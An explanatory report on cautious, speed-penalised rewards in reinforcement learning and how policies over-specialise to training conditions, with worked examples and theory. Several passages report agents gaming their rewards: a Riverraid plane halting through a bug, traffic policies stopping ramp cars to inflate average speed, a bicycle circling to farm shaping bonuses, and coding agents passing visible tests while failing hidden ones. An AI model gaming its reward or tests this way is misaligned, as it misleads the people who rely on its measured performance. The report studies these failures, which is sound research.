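# Cautious rewards and over-specialisation in reinforcement learning: when penalising speed and other risks helps in unseen conditions

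## Rewards, policies and unseen conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the program observes. Such policies are used to race drones, walk robots over rough ground and drive simulated cars. They tend to perform well in the conditions they were trained in, but a car whose policy learned to corner on dry asphalt may slide off the same bend in the rain. This report calls the fault over-specialisation, meaning high performance that depends on details of the training conditions and disappears when they change.

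One possible remedy lies in the reward. A cautious reward is an ordinary reward minus a penalty on risky or extreme behaviour, such as speed, motor torque, jerky movement or closeness to obstacles:

cautious reward = ordinary reward − λ · penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Constrained reinforcement learning instead measures the unwanted behaviour separately and keeps it below a limit. Calling rewards with such a penalty "conservative" would be misleading, because the word already has another meaning in learning from fixed datasets. There the program cannot try anything new, and a conservative method gives deliberately low value estimates to actions missing from the data.

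### A driving task as a decision process

In the highway task of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, an agent drives a car on a four-lane road with 50 others for 40 seconds and chooses one manoeuvre per second, such as speeding up or changing lane. Farama's *Highway*, the manual page for the task, describes the objective as driving fast without colliding, with a further reward for keeping to the right.

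The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the model consists of a set of states s (here, the positions and speeds of the cars), a set of actions a, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

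return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count towards that return. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 90% of its value with γ = 0.99, but only about 35% with γ = 0.9. With a low γ, the penalty for a distant crash therefore reduces the return very little.

Farama's *Rewards* gives the formula behind most of the simulator's tasks, a speed term minus a collision term:

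R = α · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − β · collision

Here v is the car's speed, and "collision" is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The default weights in Farama's *Getting Started* are α = 0.4 and β = 1. In Farama's default highway settings, the speed term rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to its full value at 30.

With these numbers, a car that crashes can collect more reward than one that doesn't. Ignoring the discount and the right-lane bonus, a car that holds 30 m/s and crashes after 30 seconds collects 30 × 0.4 − 1 = 11, while a car that holds 25 m/s and finishes the 40 seconds unharmed collects 40 × 0.2 = 8. The simulator avoids this by rescaling every reward to lie between 0 and 1. The crashing car then collects about 29 and the slower car about 34, because each second of survival now earns some reward.

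Farama justifies the rescaling partly by saying that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true when every episode lasts equally long. When a crash ends the episode, as in the example, the constant changes how much reward the car loses by crashing, so it can change the optimal policy. Farama in effect concedes this on the same manual page, where it explains the ban on negative rewards by noting that a car that expects mostly negative rewards may do best to crash early and avoid further losses. A speed penalty large enough to make the reward negative can cause the same problem.

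The designers also deliberately left out of the formula any reward for a safe following distance. They expect the policy to learn to keep its distance because the car ahead might brake at any time. But if the simulated cars ahead rarely brake hard during training, keeping a distance earns the policy very little reward.

### Training reward and task metric

The highway formula is a training reward, the function that the learning algorithm maximises. A task metric instead measures what people want from a car, such as reaching the destination without a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, groups the metrics in use into task completion, safety and comfort, efficiency, and overall quality. It counts return as a measure of overall quality, although return reflects only the task's reward function.

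Return is a poor way to compare policies trained with different rewards. Suppose one car trains with a speed penalty and another without. If the score includes the penalty, the slower car will probably win, and if it omits the penalty, the faster one will. Neither result shows which car crashes less. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robotics, where differing reward formulas make cumulative reward hard to compare across methods. Success rate, the share of trials in which the policy completes the task, avoids this problem, but it hides how the failures happened, and two policies with equal success rates can differ a good deal in robustness.

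In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat rewards and penalties on driving style as a warning sign. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping, which adds reward for how the car drives to the reward for what it achieves. The shaping encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles and not changing lanes. This can backfire. For example, a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. They recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both returns.

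A speed penalty is open to the same suspicion, since speed is usually a means and rarely the outcome people care about. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on results in unseen conditions, which Knox and colleagues' argument does not address. Their advice on reporting holds either way. The task metric has to stay fixed while the training reward varies, so that the results can be compared meaningfully.

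### Conditions and the generalisation gap

A single decision process describes one set of conditions, so for a car that trains on one surface and drives on another, researchers use a contextual Markov decision process, a family of decision processes indexed by a context c. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which all members share the same states, actions and reward, and only the transition function P^c(s′ | s, a) differs. If c is grip, braking from 25 m/s is the same action in the same state on dry asphalt and on ice, but the probabilities for where the car ends up are very different. The context stays fixed within an episode, and the policy often cannot observe it.

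The policy trains on one set of contexts and then faces another. The generalisation gap is the difference in its average performance J:

gap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts)

Kirk and colleagues define J as expected return, but to compare different training rewards, J has to be the task metric, for the reasons above. They call the setting zero-shot policy transfer, meaning that the policy is used in new contexts without further training, although a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode. Test contexts can lie inside the range of the training contexts or outside it ("out-of-distribution"). An intermediate case is a test that combines rain and heavy traffic when training included each but never both together.

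In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) trained policies in the simulator Gran Turismo 7 on the more typical 80% of about 500 car models and tested them on the 20% with the most unusual specifications. On the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, a policy given only its current observations completed a lap with 95.87% of the familiar car models and 81.88% of the unseen ones. In a second, more controlled set-up, they varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of the defaults in training, and between 50% and 150% in testing.

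On a short rallycross track, the same kind of policy finished with every car, familiar or not, but it was slower with unseen cars. Its lap time rose from 0.932 of the built-in driver's time in the same car to 0.956. Another policy, which received each car's specifications as an input, was marginally the fastest on that track with familiar cars, but its completion rate fell from 100% with those cars to 85% with unseen ones. These figures are averages over three training runs, which are too few to settle small differences, but the fall in completion rate is not small.

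A small gap between training and test performance does not show that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The same is true of a policy that never moves the car. A heavy speed penalty can likewise shrink the gap simply by making the policy worse in training. Kirk and colleagues recommend performance in the test contexts as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

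### What can change

The conditions that matter for cars and robots fall into five groups, which enter the decision process at different points.

| Kind of change | Examples | What it alters in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | grip, mass, wind, payload | transition function |
| Layout | a new road network, walls or terrain in new places | starting states and the states the policy can reach |
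| Other road users | denser traffic, drivers who brake harder | transition function, since other agents count as part of the environment |
| Appearance | lighting, weather, textures, camera angle | what the policy observes |
| Hardware | weaker motors, delays, sensor noise, wear | transition function, observations or both |

The rules can also change. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, mentions a self-driving car that crosses from the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, into a country that has one. Such a change alters the task itself, so a fixed task metric no longer covers it.

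Researchers have not studied these groups equally. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations and only 19 the dynamics. Changed graphics and rearranged objects are easier to program than adjustable physics. But a penalty on speed is most obviously relevant when dynamics such as grip and mass change, so the popular benchmarks of that time left much of the question untested.

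Moving from a simulator to a physical machine usually brings several of these changes at once. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's results in each. No simulator is perfect, so the environments will always differ, but a policy can still transfer well if it is insensitive to the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a robot is less sensitive to modelling errors, actuator delays and noisy perception when it moves more slowly. For example, a battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque that the motors can deliver, and this matters most to a robot operating at the limit of its performance.

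A more common approach is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics or appearance during training so that the policy encounters many conditions. Randomisation covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary, so *Physical AI* (2026) calls for direct tests of real-world transfer. Randomisation also reduces performance, because a policy that cannot identify its environment has to do what works on average. Biedenkapp observes that the result is often suboptimal in each individual environment.

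No such compromise works for some changes. Benad and colleagues call contexts "overlapping" when one policy can do well in all of them without knowing which one it is in, as with moderate changes in mass or gravity. Normal and reversed controls do not overlap, so a policy with neither memory nor knowledge of the context must do badly with at least one of them. A cautious reward does not give the policy that knowledge, so it can plausibly help only when contexts overlap. For example, driving slowly is useful on ice but does little for a car whose steering is reversed.

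### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

Does an added term in the reward change which policy is best? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of additions that never do. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding potential-based shaping terms to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over an episode, the discounted terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) plus a final term for the last state. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, discounting removes the final term in an endless task if the potentials are bounded, and setting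 the potential of every terminal state to zero removes it in a task that ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

Additions without this form can produce a policy that never reaches the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back nets +1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by repeating the pair. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which the learned policy steered the bicycle in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal also subtracts 3 for each step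 back, so the loop no longer gains points.

The same comparison works for speed. With the potential Φ(s) = −λv and no discounting, the added reward per step is λ(v − v′), so the car loses reward when it accelerates and regains the same amount when it brakes. Holding 30 m/s for half a minute adds no further penalty. An ordinary speed penalty subtracts λv in every step, so the total penalty grows with each second of fast driving. That total depends on the policy, so the ranking of policies can change.

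A speed penalty works only if it changes the optimal policy. Otherwise, a fully trained policy would still skid on the same wet bend. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, so a policy whose training stops early may still come out different. As Bahrpeyma states the theorem, only the potential form guarantees the same optimum in every environment. A speed penalty can therefore change the optimum, but one with a small λ may not do so in a particular environment. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful cases of reinforcement learning on robots relied on simpler, direct shaping terms, which lack this guarantee.

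Without the guarantee, a perfectly trained cautious policy can at best match a perfectly trained ordinary one on the original reward in the original conditions. Any advantage has to appear on the task metric or in conditions absent from training.

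## How maximising reward ties a policy to its training setting

Training maximises return only in the training conditions, so a policy's behaviour in other conditions doesn't affect its score. The policy can therefore over-specialise by operating at the physical limit of its training conditions, exploiting errors in the simulator, memorising one successful sequence of actions, or learning a goal that matches the reward only during training. A speed penalty can plausibly help a policy that operates at the limit, and it can help with simulator errors that matter mainly at high speed, but it does little about memorised actions or wrong goals.

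### Operating at the physical limit

A car's tyres can supply a limited force before they slide, and a fast lap uses nearly all of it. In *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024) trained policies in a race simulator where grip limits the car's total acceleration to 1.15 times that of gravity. The standard policies trained with a penalty for exceeding this limit. Others used action mapping, which converts every policy output into a command within the limit. With the learning algorithm TD3, the best lap on an 860-metre track took 47.28 seconds with the penalty and 36.94 with action mapping, and the faster policy cornered closer to the limit.

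While grip stays constant, a car that keeps some in reserve loses time and gets no reward for the unused grip. But if grip falls by 10% after training, a car that cornered at the limit will slide off the same bend at its usual speed. The highest possible cornering speed varies with the square root of grip, so a car that had cornered a little over 5% below the original limit would stay on the road. Action mapping doesn't provide this margin. Wang and colleagues can adapt it to another surface by changing the limit in the calculation, but only if the new grip is known.

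The penalty in this experiment did not make the policies reliable either. By the end of training, TD3 with action mapping completed two faultless laps in 90% of its evaluation runs, while every other policy managed this in fewer than half. A penalty for exceeding the grip limit also differs from a speed penalty, which applies well before the car reaches that limit.

In *Race to Recovery* (2026), a simulated small-scale race car earned reward for progress along the track and lost reward for leaving it. The reward did not prescribe a driving style, and the policy learned to drift, which is the fastest way through a corner on a slippery surface. A policy that relies on drifting therefore depends on the surface staying slippery.

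The reward produces this lack of margin only when training conditions are fixed. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in simulation for a real one-eighth-scale car. Their reward counted progress along the track, with a penalty of 1 for leaving it and none for speed. When they varied tyre grip more widely during training, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less far off the track. This is the usual compromise of domain randomisation, because the policy had no memory from which to work out the current grip.

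The same reward thus produced more cautious driving once the conditions varied. A speed penalty can add some of that caution by hand, which could be useful when nobody knows which conditions to vary. However, more caution was not always safer. When Czechmanowski and colleagues varied all of the car's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, the policies were slower and strayed further off the track than those trained with varied grip alone.

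### Exploiting errors in the simulator

A policy can earn reward from behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found an example in the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, so they collected the survival reward without flying. A speed penalty would make this exploit more attractive, since a stationary plane incurs no penalty.

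Penalties are better suited to errors that involve fast or abrupt movement. Czechmanowski and colleagues compared a policy that set a car's wheel speed directly with one that could change it only gradually. The two performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real track the policy with direct control was too aggressive. It often crossed the track boundary by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. In simulation, abrupt commands had neither raised nor lowered its reward. The researchers solved the problem by restricting the available actions, and a penalty on abrupt commands is meant to discourage the same behaviour.

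Other errors make a policy slow instead of reckless. A real steering motor takes time to respond, and Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator without this delay. On the real car it steered too late and averaged 6.79 seconds a lap, against 5.77 for the policy trained with the delay, though it strayed less far off the track. A more accurate simulator solved the problem, while a speed penalty would only have slowed the car further.

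### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

The reward can also be flawed even when the simulator is accurate. A policy trained on a flawed reward may fail even in its training conditions, so this problem is separate from over-specialisation. The two are related, however, because both can get worse as the policy gets better at maximising its reward.

Pan and colleagues were the first to study this effect systematically. They built nine flawed training rewards, which they called proxies, across four tasks (traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and Riverraid). They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the "true" reward. They also made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four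 of those it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

In one traffic task, some cars had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward depended on commuting time and acceleration, but the proxy replaced commuting time with the average speed of all cars. Policies with small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, leaving the passengers stuck. Average speed still rose, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. Penalising the merging cars' speed would not have helped, because they were already stationary.

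Some of the proxies penalised the agent's movement too lightly. In traffic, under-penalising acceleration did no harm, but under-penalising lane changes lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, under-penalising jerky movement did no harm as the networks grew. When Pan and colleagues instead trained an agent for longer, its true reward first rose and then fell.

The choice of true reward was partly a judgement. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger networks reduced the risk but cost more overall because they used more insulin, a result many patients would not call a failure.

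In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, and the true reward sometimes fell anyway. This is possible because a correlation describes only the situations that a particular policy encounters. A more capable policy may reach situations where the two rewards diverge. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, built a training method on this observation. They start from a trusted reference policy and assume that the proxy R has correlation r with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They then train a new policy against the worst true reward that fits the assumption, which amounts to maximising

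r · E[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R]²)

Here E[R] is the new policy's average proxy reward, with the reward rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the reference policy. The formula is another kind of cautious reward. It penalises unfamiliar behaviour, whether fast or slow, and the penalty has more weight when the proxy is less trustworthy. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method, and competitive true rewards.

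Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy reward itself. Their method compares pairs of trajectories and mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrates. It matched or beat the alternatives on tasks from Pan and colleagues' benchmark, although the preferences in these experiments came from a formula, not people.

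More recent work on programming agents suggests that greater capability doesn't always make exploitation worse. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then scored the programs on hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but every model had a gap. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as exploitation, but a weaker model may have failed hidden tests because it couldn't build a working program. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in another programming environment, where exploitation appeared only above a certain model size.

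### Memorising one sequence of actions

Even with a correct reward and an accurate simulator, a policy may learn very little about the task. If a robot arm always throws at a target in the same place, a policy that repeats one good throw gets as much reward as one that uses the target's position.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. The simulator's random seed sets the position of the box. They trained policies on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. The average test return (higher is better) rose from −101 after training on one seed to −75 on two, −53 on five and −50 on 100.

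They also randomised the reward in parts of the state space, so that it no longer reflected the task there. A policy trained on one seed easily learned the arbitrary rewards. Learning them was much harder with 100 seeds, and the policy concentrated on what remained of the true reward. Memorising thus becomes less effective as training becomes more varied.

The variety a policy needs in training depends on the task and on what changes afterwards. In a harder version with five boxes, only one of which counted, policies trained on 100 seeds still did worse on unseen ones. Noise in the observations was a separate problem. In the original task, strong noise lowered the return of the policy trained on 100 seeds from −50 to −94, almost as low as the single-seed policy's return without noise.

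### Racing drones that know one track

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing et al., 2026) reports similar memorisation in drone racing, where a drone must fly through a series of gates in order. The policies received the drone's motion and the relative positions of the next two gates, so they had the information needed to fly an unfamiliar track. But the specialists, which were trained on a single track, completed essentially none of the unseen tracks.

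Two tests suggest why. In one, the researchers placed an extra gate on the path a specialist already flew. The drone didn't need to change course, but the gate changed what the policy observed. The drone cleared the extra gate, then became unstable and crashed. In the other test, a specialist on a new track turned right at the first gate because the first turn on its training track had been to the right, and it crashed.

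Green and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates future return from each position. The estimates were high only along one narrow corridor for a specialist, but across a broad region leading through the gate for a policy trained on many tracks. They conclude that the specialists had in effect memorised a trajectory.

To train this second policy, the generalist, they generated tracks by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points and placing gates along it. The policy trained in 96 simulated environments at once. When its reward on a track stopped improving, the system usually replaced that track with a new one, which happened about 3,000 times. Training on several tracks at once was important because when they trained a policy on four tracks one after another, its success on each earlier track fell to zero after it moved to the next.

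Green and colleagues tested the policies on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 runs on each. The generalist succeeded in 69.8% of runs, and a version that flew from camera images succeeded in 60.8%. An earlier generalist called Environment as Policy succeeded in 2.4%, and the specialists in 0.0%. The comparison favours the new generalist, since 31 of the 40 tracks came from the same generator as its training tracks. They have not yet tested the policies on very different kinds of track, or with moving gates or new obstacles.

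The other nine test tracks were human-designed. Lap times on four of them show how much speed the generalist gave up compared with specialists that had each trained on the track where they were timed. The generalist had seen none of these tracks.

| Track | Specialist, simulated (s) | Generalist, simulated (s) | Earlier generalist, simulated (s) | Generalist, real drone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
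| Figure8 | 2.546 | 2.940 | 4.746 | 3.273 |
| BigS | 4.099 | 4.514 | 7.513 | 4.633 |
| Kidney | 2.340 | 3.202 | 4.943 | 3.511 |
| SplitS | 4.700 | 5.140 | crash | 5.278 |

Green and colleagues report that the generalist was 14.52% slower than the specialists, with the average difference expressed as a share of the generalist's own lap time. Measured the more usual way, against the specialists' times, its laps took about 18% longer on average, from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney. Its laps took 37.73% less time than the earlier generalist's on the three tracks that both completed. On a real drone, it completed all four tracks without a failure, and its laps took 6.575% longer on average than in simulation.

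After further training on a single track, the generalist flew faster laps than a specialist trained from scratch, and it needed only 23.19% as many training iterations. The specialists therefore did not need to be narrow to be fast, and a policy can learn general skills first and specialise later.

The generalist needed suitable training tracks to succeed, and a cautious reward does not explain its success. The reward did include small penalties on fast rotation and abrupt commands. But when the researchers replaced the generated training tracks with randomly placed gates, the policy's score on unseen tracks, which combines success and lap time, fell by half.

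The earlier generalist failed on nearly all the tracks, even though the researchers had limited its thrust, and so its speed, to help it generalise. This was not a controlled test of slower flight, since the two generalists also trained on different tracks, but the result is what one would expect if the policy had never learned to respond to unfamiliar gates. Flying slowly gives a drone more time to correct its course, which helps only if the policy can choose the right correction.

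### Learning the wrong goal

Varied training can teach a policy general skills and still leave it with the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates many different levels, so memorising a single route isn't enough. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

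When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Reaching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

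A speed penalty cannot separate two such goals. Suppose that the intended reward R and another reward R′ are equal in every situation that arises in training. Subtracting the same penalty from both leaves them equal:

R − λ · penalty = R′ − λ · penalty

The penalised agent may run more slowly, but training still contains no evidence about which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels. The agent then became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, because running to the right no longer always earned the reward in training.

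## Why a penalty on speed can help: a worked example and the theory

The example of a car taking a single bend shows how a speed penalty can keep the car on the road when grip falls, and why the right size of penalty depends on facts missing from training.

### One bend, three levels of grip

A car of mass m at speed v needs a sideways force of mv²/r to follow a bend of radius r. Its tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the grip and g the acceleration due to gravity. The highest speed at which the car stays on the road is therefore

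v = √(μgr)

For a radius of 50 metres, the limit is 21.0 m/s at a grip of 0.9, 17.2 at 0.6 and 14.0 at 0.4. Suppose that a policy trains only at a grip of 0.9, cannot observe the grip, and simply chooses one speed for the bend. Its training reward is

v − λv²

This reward peaks at v = 1/(2λ). The car slides off in training above 21.0 m/s, so if the peak is higher than that, the policy settles on 21.0 m/s.

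In testing, the grip is 0.9 in 60% of runs, 0.6 in 30% and 0.4 in 10%. The task metric is the car's speed if it gets round the bend and −50 if it crashes. Without a speed penalty, the car crashes whenever the grip is below 0.9, so its average score is 0.6 × 21.0 − 0.4 × 50 = −7.4. The table shows the average score for this case and three other penalty weights, both with this crash score and with a milder one of −10.

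| λ | Speed (m/s) | Chance of a crash in testing | Test score if a crash is −50 | Test score if a crash is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 40% | −7.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.0295 | 16.9 | 10% | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.036 | 13.9 | 0% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If a crash scores −50, the best of these weights is 0.036, which keeps the car on the road at every grip. If a crash scores −10, the best weight is 0.0295. The car crashes in one run out of ten, but its higher speed in the other nine gains more than the crash loses. The best λ therefore depends on how bad a crash is and how often each grip occurs, neither of which appears in the training reward.

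Caution lowers the score in the training conditions. At a grip of 0.9, the car with λ = 0.036 scores 13.9 instead of 21.0, a loss of a third. If the road always stayed dry, this loss would bring no benefit. Raising λ further to 0.05 lowers the score in training and testing, although the generalisation gap is zero at both values of λ.

A penalty can also be too small to have any effect. If λ is below about 0.024, the reward still peaks above 21.0 m/s, so the car drives as it would without a penalty. A researcher who tried only 0.01 and 0.02 would wrongly conclude that speed penalties don't work. Small changes in λ also matter near the best value. Lowering λ from 0.036 to 0.035 raises the speed to 14.3 m/s, just over the limit for the most slippery road. If a crash scores −50, the test score then falls from 13.9 to 7.9.

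The shape of the penalty also matters. A penalty of λv would make the reward (1 − λ)v, which is highest at the maximum speed for any λ below 1 and at a standstill for any λ above 1. With a squared penalty, each extra metre per second adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best speed can lie between these extremes. A potential-based term would leave the chosen speed at 21.0 m/s, because it never changes the optimal policy.

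This example uses invented probabilities, so it shows only that a speed penalty can help. Training on all three grips, with crashes counted in the reward, would also slow the car, as varied grip did for the one-eighth-scale race car. A policy that could observe the grip would do better still, because it could drive at 21.0, 17.2 or 14.0 m/s depending on the grip. It would score 19.2 on average, well above the best score possible with a single speed.

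### From simulator errors to a penalty

A similar argument applies to whole episodes. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses the simulator's errors to derive a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its simulated return. The version below assumes that rewards are never negative.

Let V(s) be the value of state s, the return that the policy can expect from s onwards in the real conditions, and let Vmax be the highest possible value. Let e(s, a) be the simulator's error for action a in state s. This error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each next state. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when no next state is possible in both the simulator and reality. For example, if a car is certain to stay on the road in the simulator but certain to slide off in reality, the error is 1.

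The derivation changes one step at a time from real to simulated:

1. Start with an episode that takes place entirely in the real conditions. Its expected return is the real return.
2. Let the simulator decide the outcome of the first action, and let the rest of the episode take place in the real conditions. Only the next state has changed, so the expected return changes by at most γ · Vmax · e(s₀, a₀).
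3. Let the simulator decide the second outcome too. The expected return changes by at most γ² · Vmax times the average error at that step, and so on for every later step.
4. Once the simulator decides every outcome, the expected return is the simulated return. The discounts γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ).

Adding up the changes gives

real return ≥ simulated return − γ/(1 − γ) · Vmax · ē

where ē is the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier steps counting for more. The average follows the policy's own path, so a policy can reduce its exposure to simulator errors by avoiding the situations in which they occur.

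The bound often gives only a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, Vmax is 100, and an average error of 1% allows a shortfall of 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99, nearly the whole return. With γ = 0.9, the same error allows a shortfall of 0.9 out of a possible 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the loss as growing with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

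Part of the weakness comes from the calculation, which keeps adding errors after the simulated and real episodes have diverged. With an error of at most 1% at every step and γ = 0.99, counting only the first divergence lowers the largest possible shortfall from 99 to about 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that grows less than proportionally with the error and is tight, including its constants. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from changing what the learning method optimises, because sharper analysis can add little more.

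The bound is more useful as a guide to the reward. Its right-hand side equals the simulated return of a policy trained on

r(s, a) − γ · Vmax · e(s, a)

This is a cautious reward whose penalty is the simulator's error. If the error grows with the square of speed, so that e = kv² for a constant k, the penalty becomes λv² with λ = γ · Vmax · k. A speed penalty is therefore a rough proxy for simulator error, and it makes sense where that error grows with speed. This happens when cornering on an uncertain surface, because tyres grip both wet and dry roads at low speed and the difference appears only near the limit of grip. The Riverraid exploit is the opposite case, because the simulator's error occurred when the plane stood still.

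Even on the bend, the squared penalty matches the risk poorly. Up to 14.0 m/s, the car stays on the road at every level of grip, as the simulator predicts, so a well-matched penalty would be zero. Above that speed, it would equal the chance of a crash multiplied by v + 50, the difference in reward between getting round and crashing, and it would jump to 6.4 just above 14.0 m/s. The squared penalty instead rises smoothly from zero and discourages speeds at which the car cannot crash, which is why λ = 0.05 slows the car for no benefit.

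Such a badly matched penalty can only provide a guarantee by making the car drive very slowly. Suppose the designer wants the penalised reward never to exceed the real score, even at a grip of 0.4. The penalty λv² must then be at least v + 50 at every speed above 14.0 m/s, which requires a λ of about 0.33, and the car would take the bend at 1.5 m/s. The much smaller λ of 0.036 works in the example because it only has to move the preferred speed below 14.0 m/s, but the bound does not guarantee this result.

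### Learning where the simulator is unreliable

MOPO, the method Yu and colleagues' paper is named after, estimates the simulator's error instead of using speed as a stand-in for it. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset. It first trains several neural networks on the recorded data, each of which predicts the next state and how uncertain that outcome is. The penalty u(s, a) is the largest of these predicted uncertainties, and the policy trains inside the learned simulator on the reward r − λu.

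If λu really is at least as large as γ · Vmax · e for every state and action, the method comes with a guarantee. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, π any other policy, and U(π) the discounted sum of u along the path of π in the simulator. Then

real(π̂) ≥ penalised(π̂) ≥ penalised(π) ≥ real(π) − 2λ · U(π)

The first inequality is the simulator-error bound. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The third holds because the simulated return of π can fall short of its real return by at most λU(π), and the penalty subtracts a further λU(π). The cautious policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that stays where the simulator is accurate, but it may be far worse than a policy that succeeds where the simulator is unreliable.

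In practice the guarantee does not apply, because the networks' predicted uncertainty can be smaller than their true error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and let the user choose λ. λ should be larger when the networks underestimate their errors and smaller when they overestimate them.

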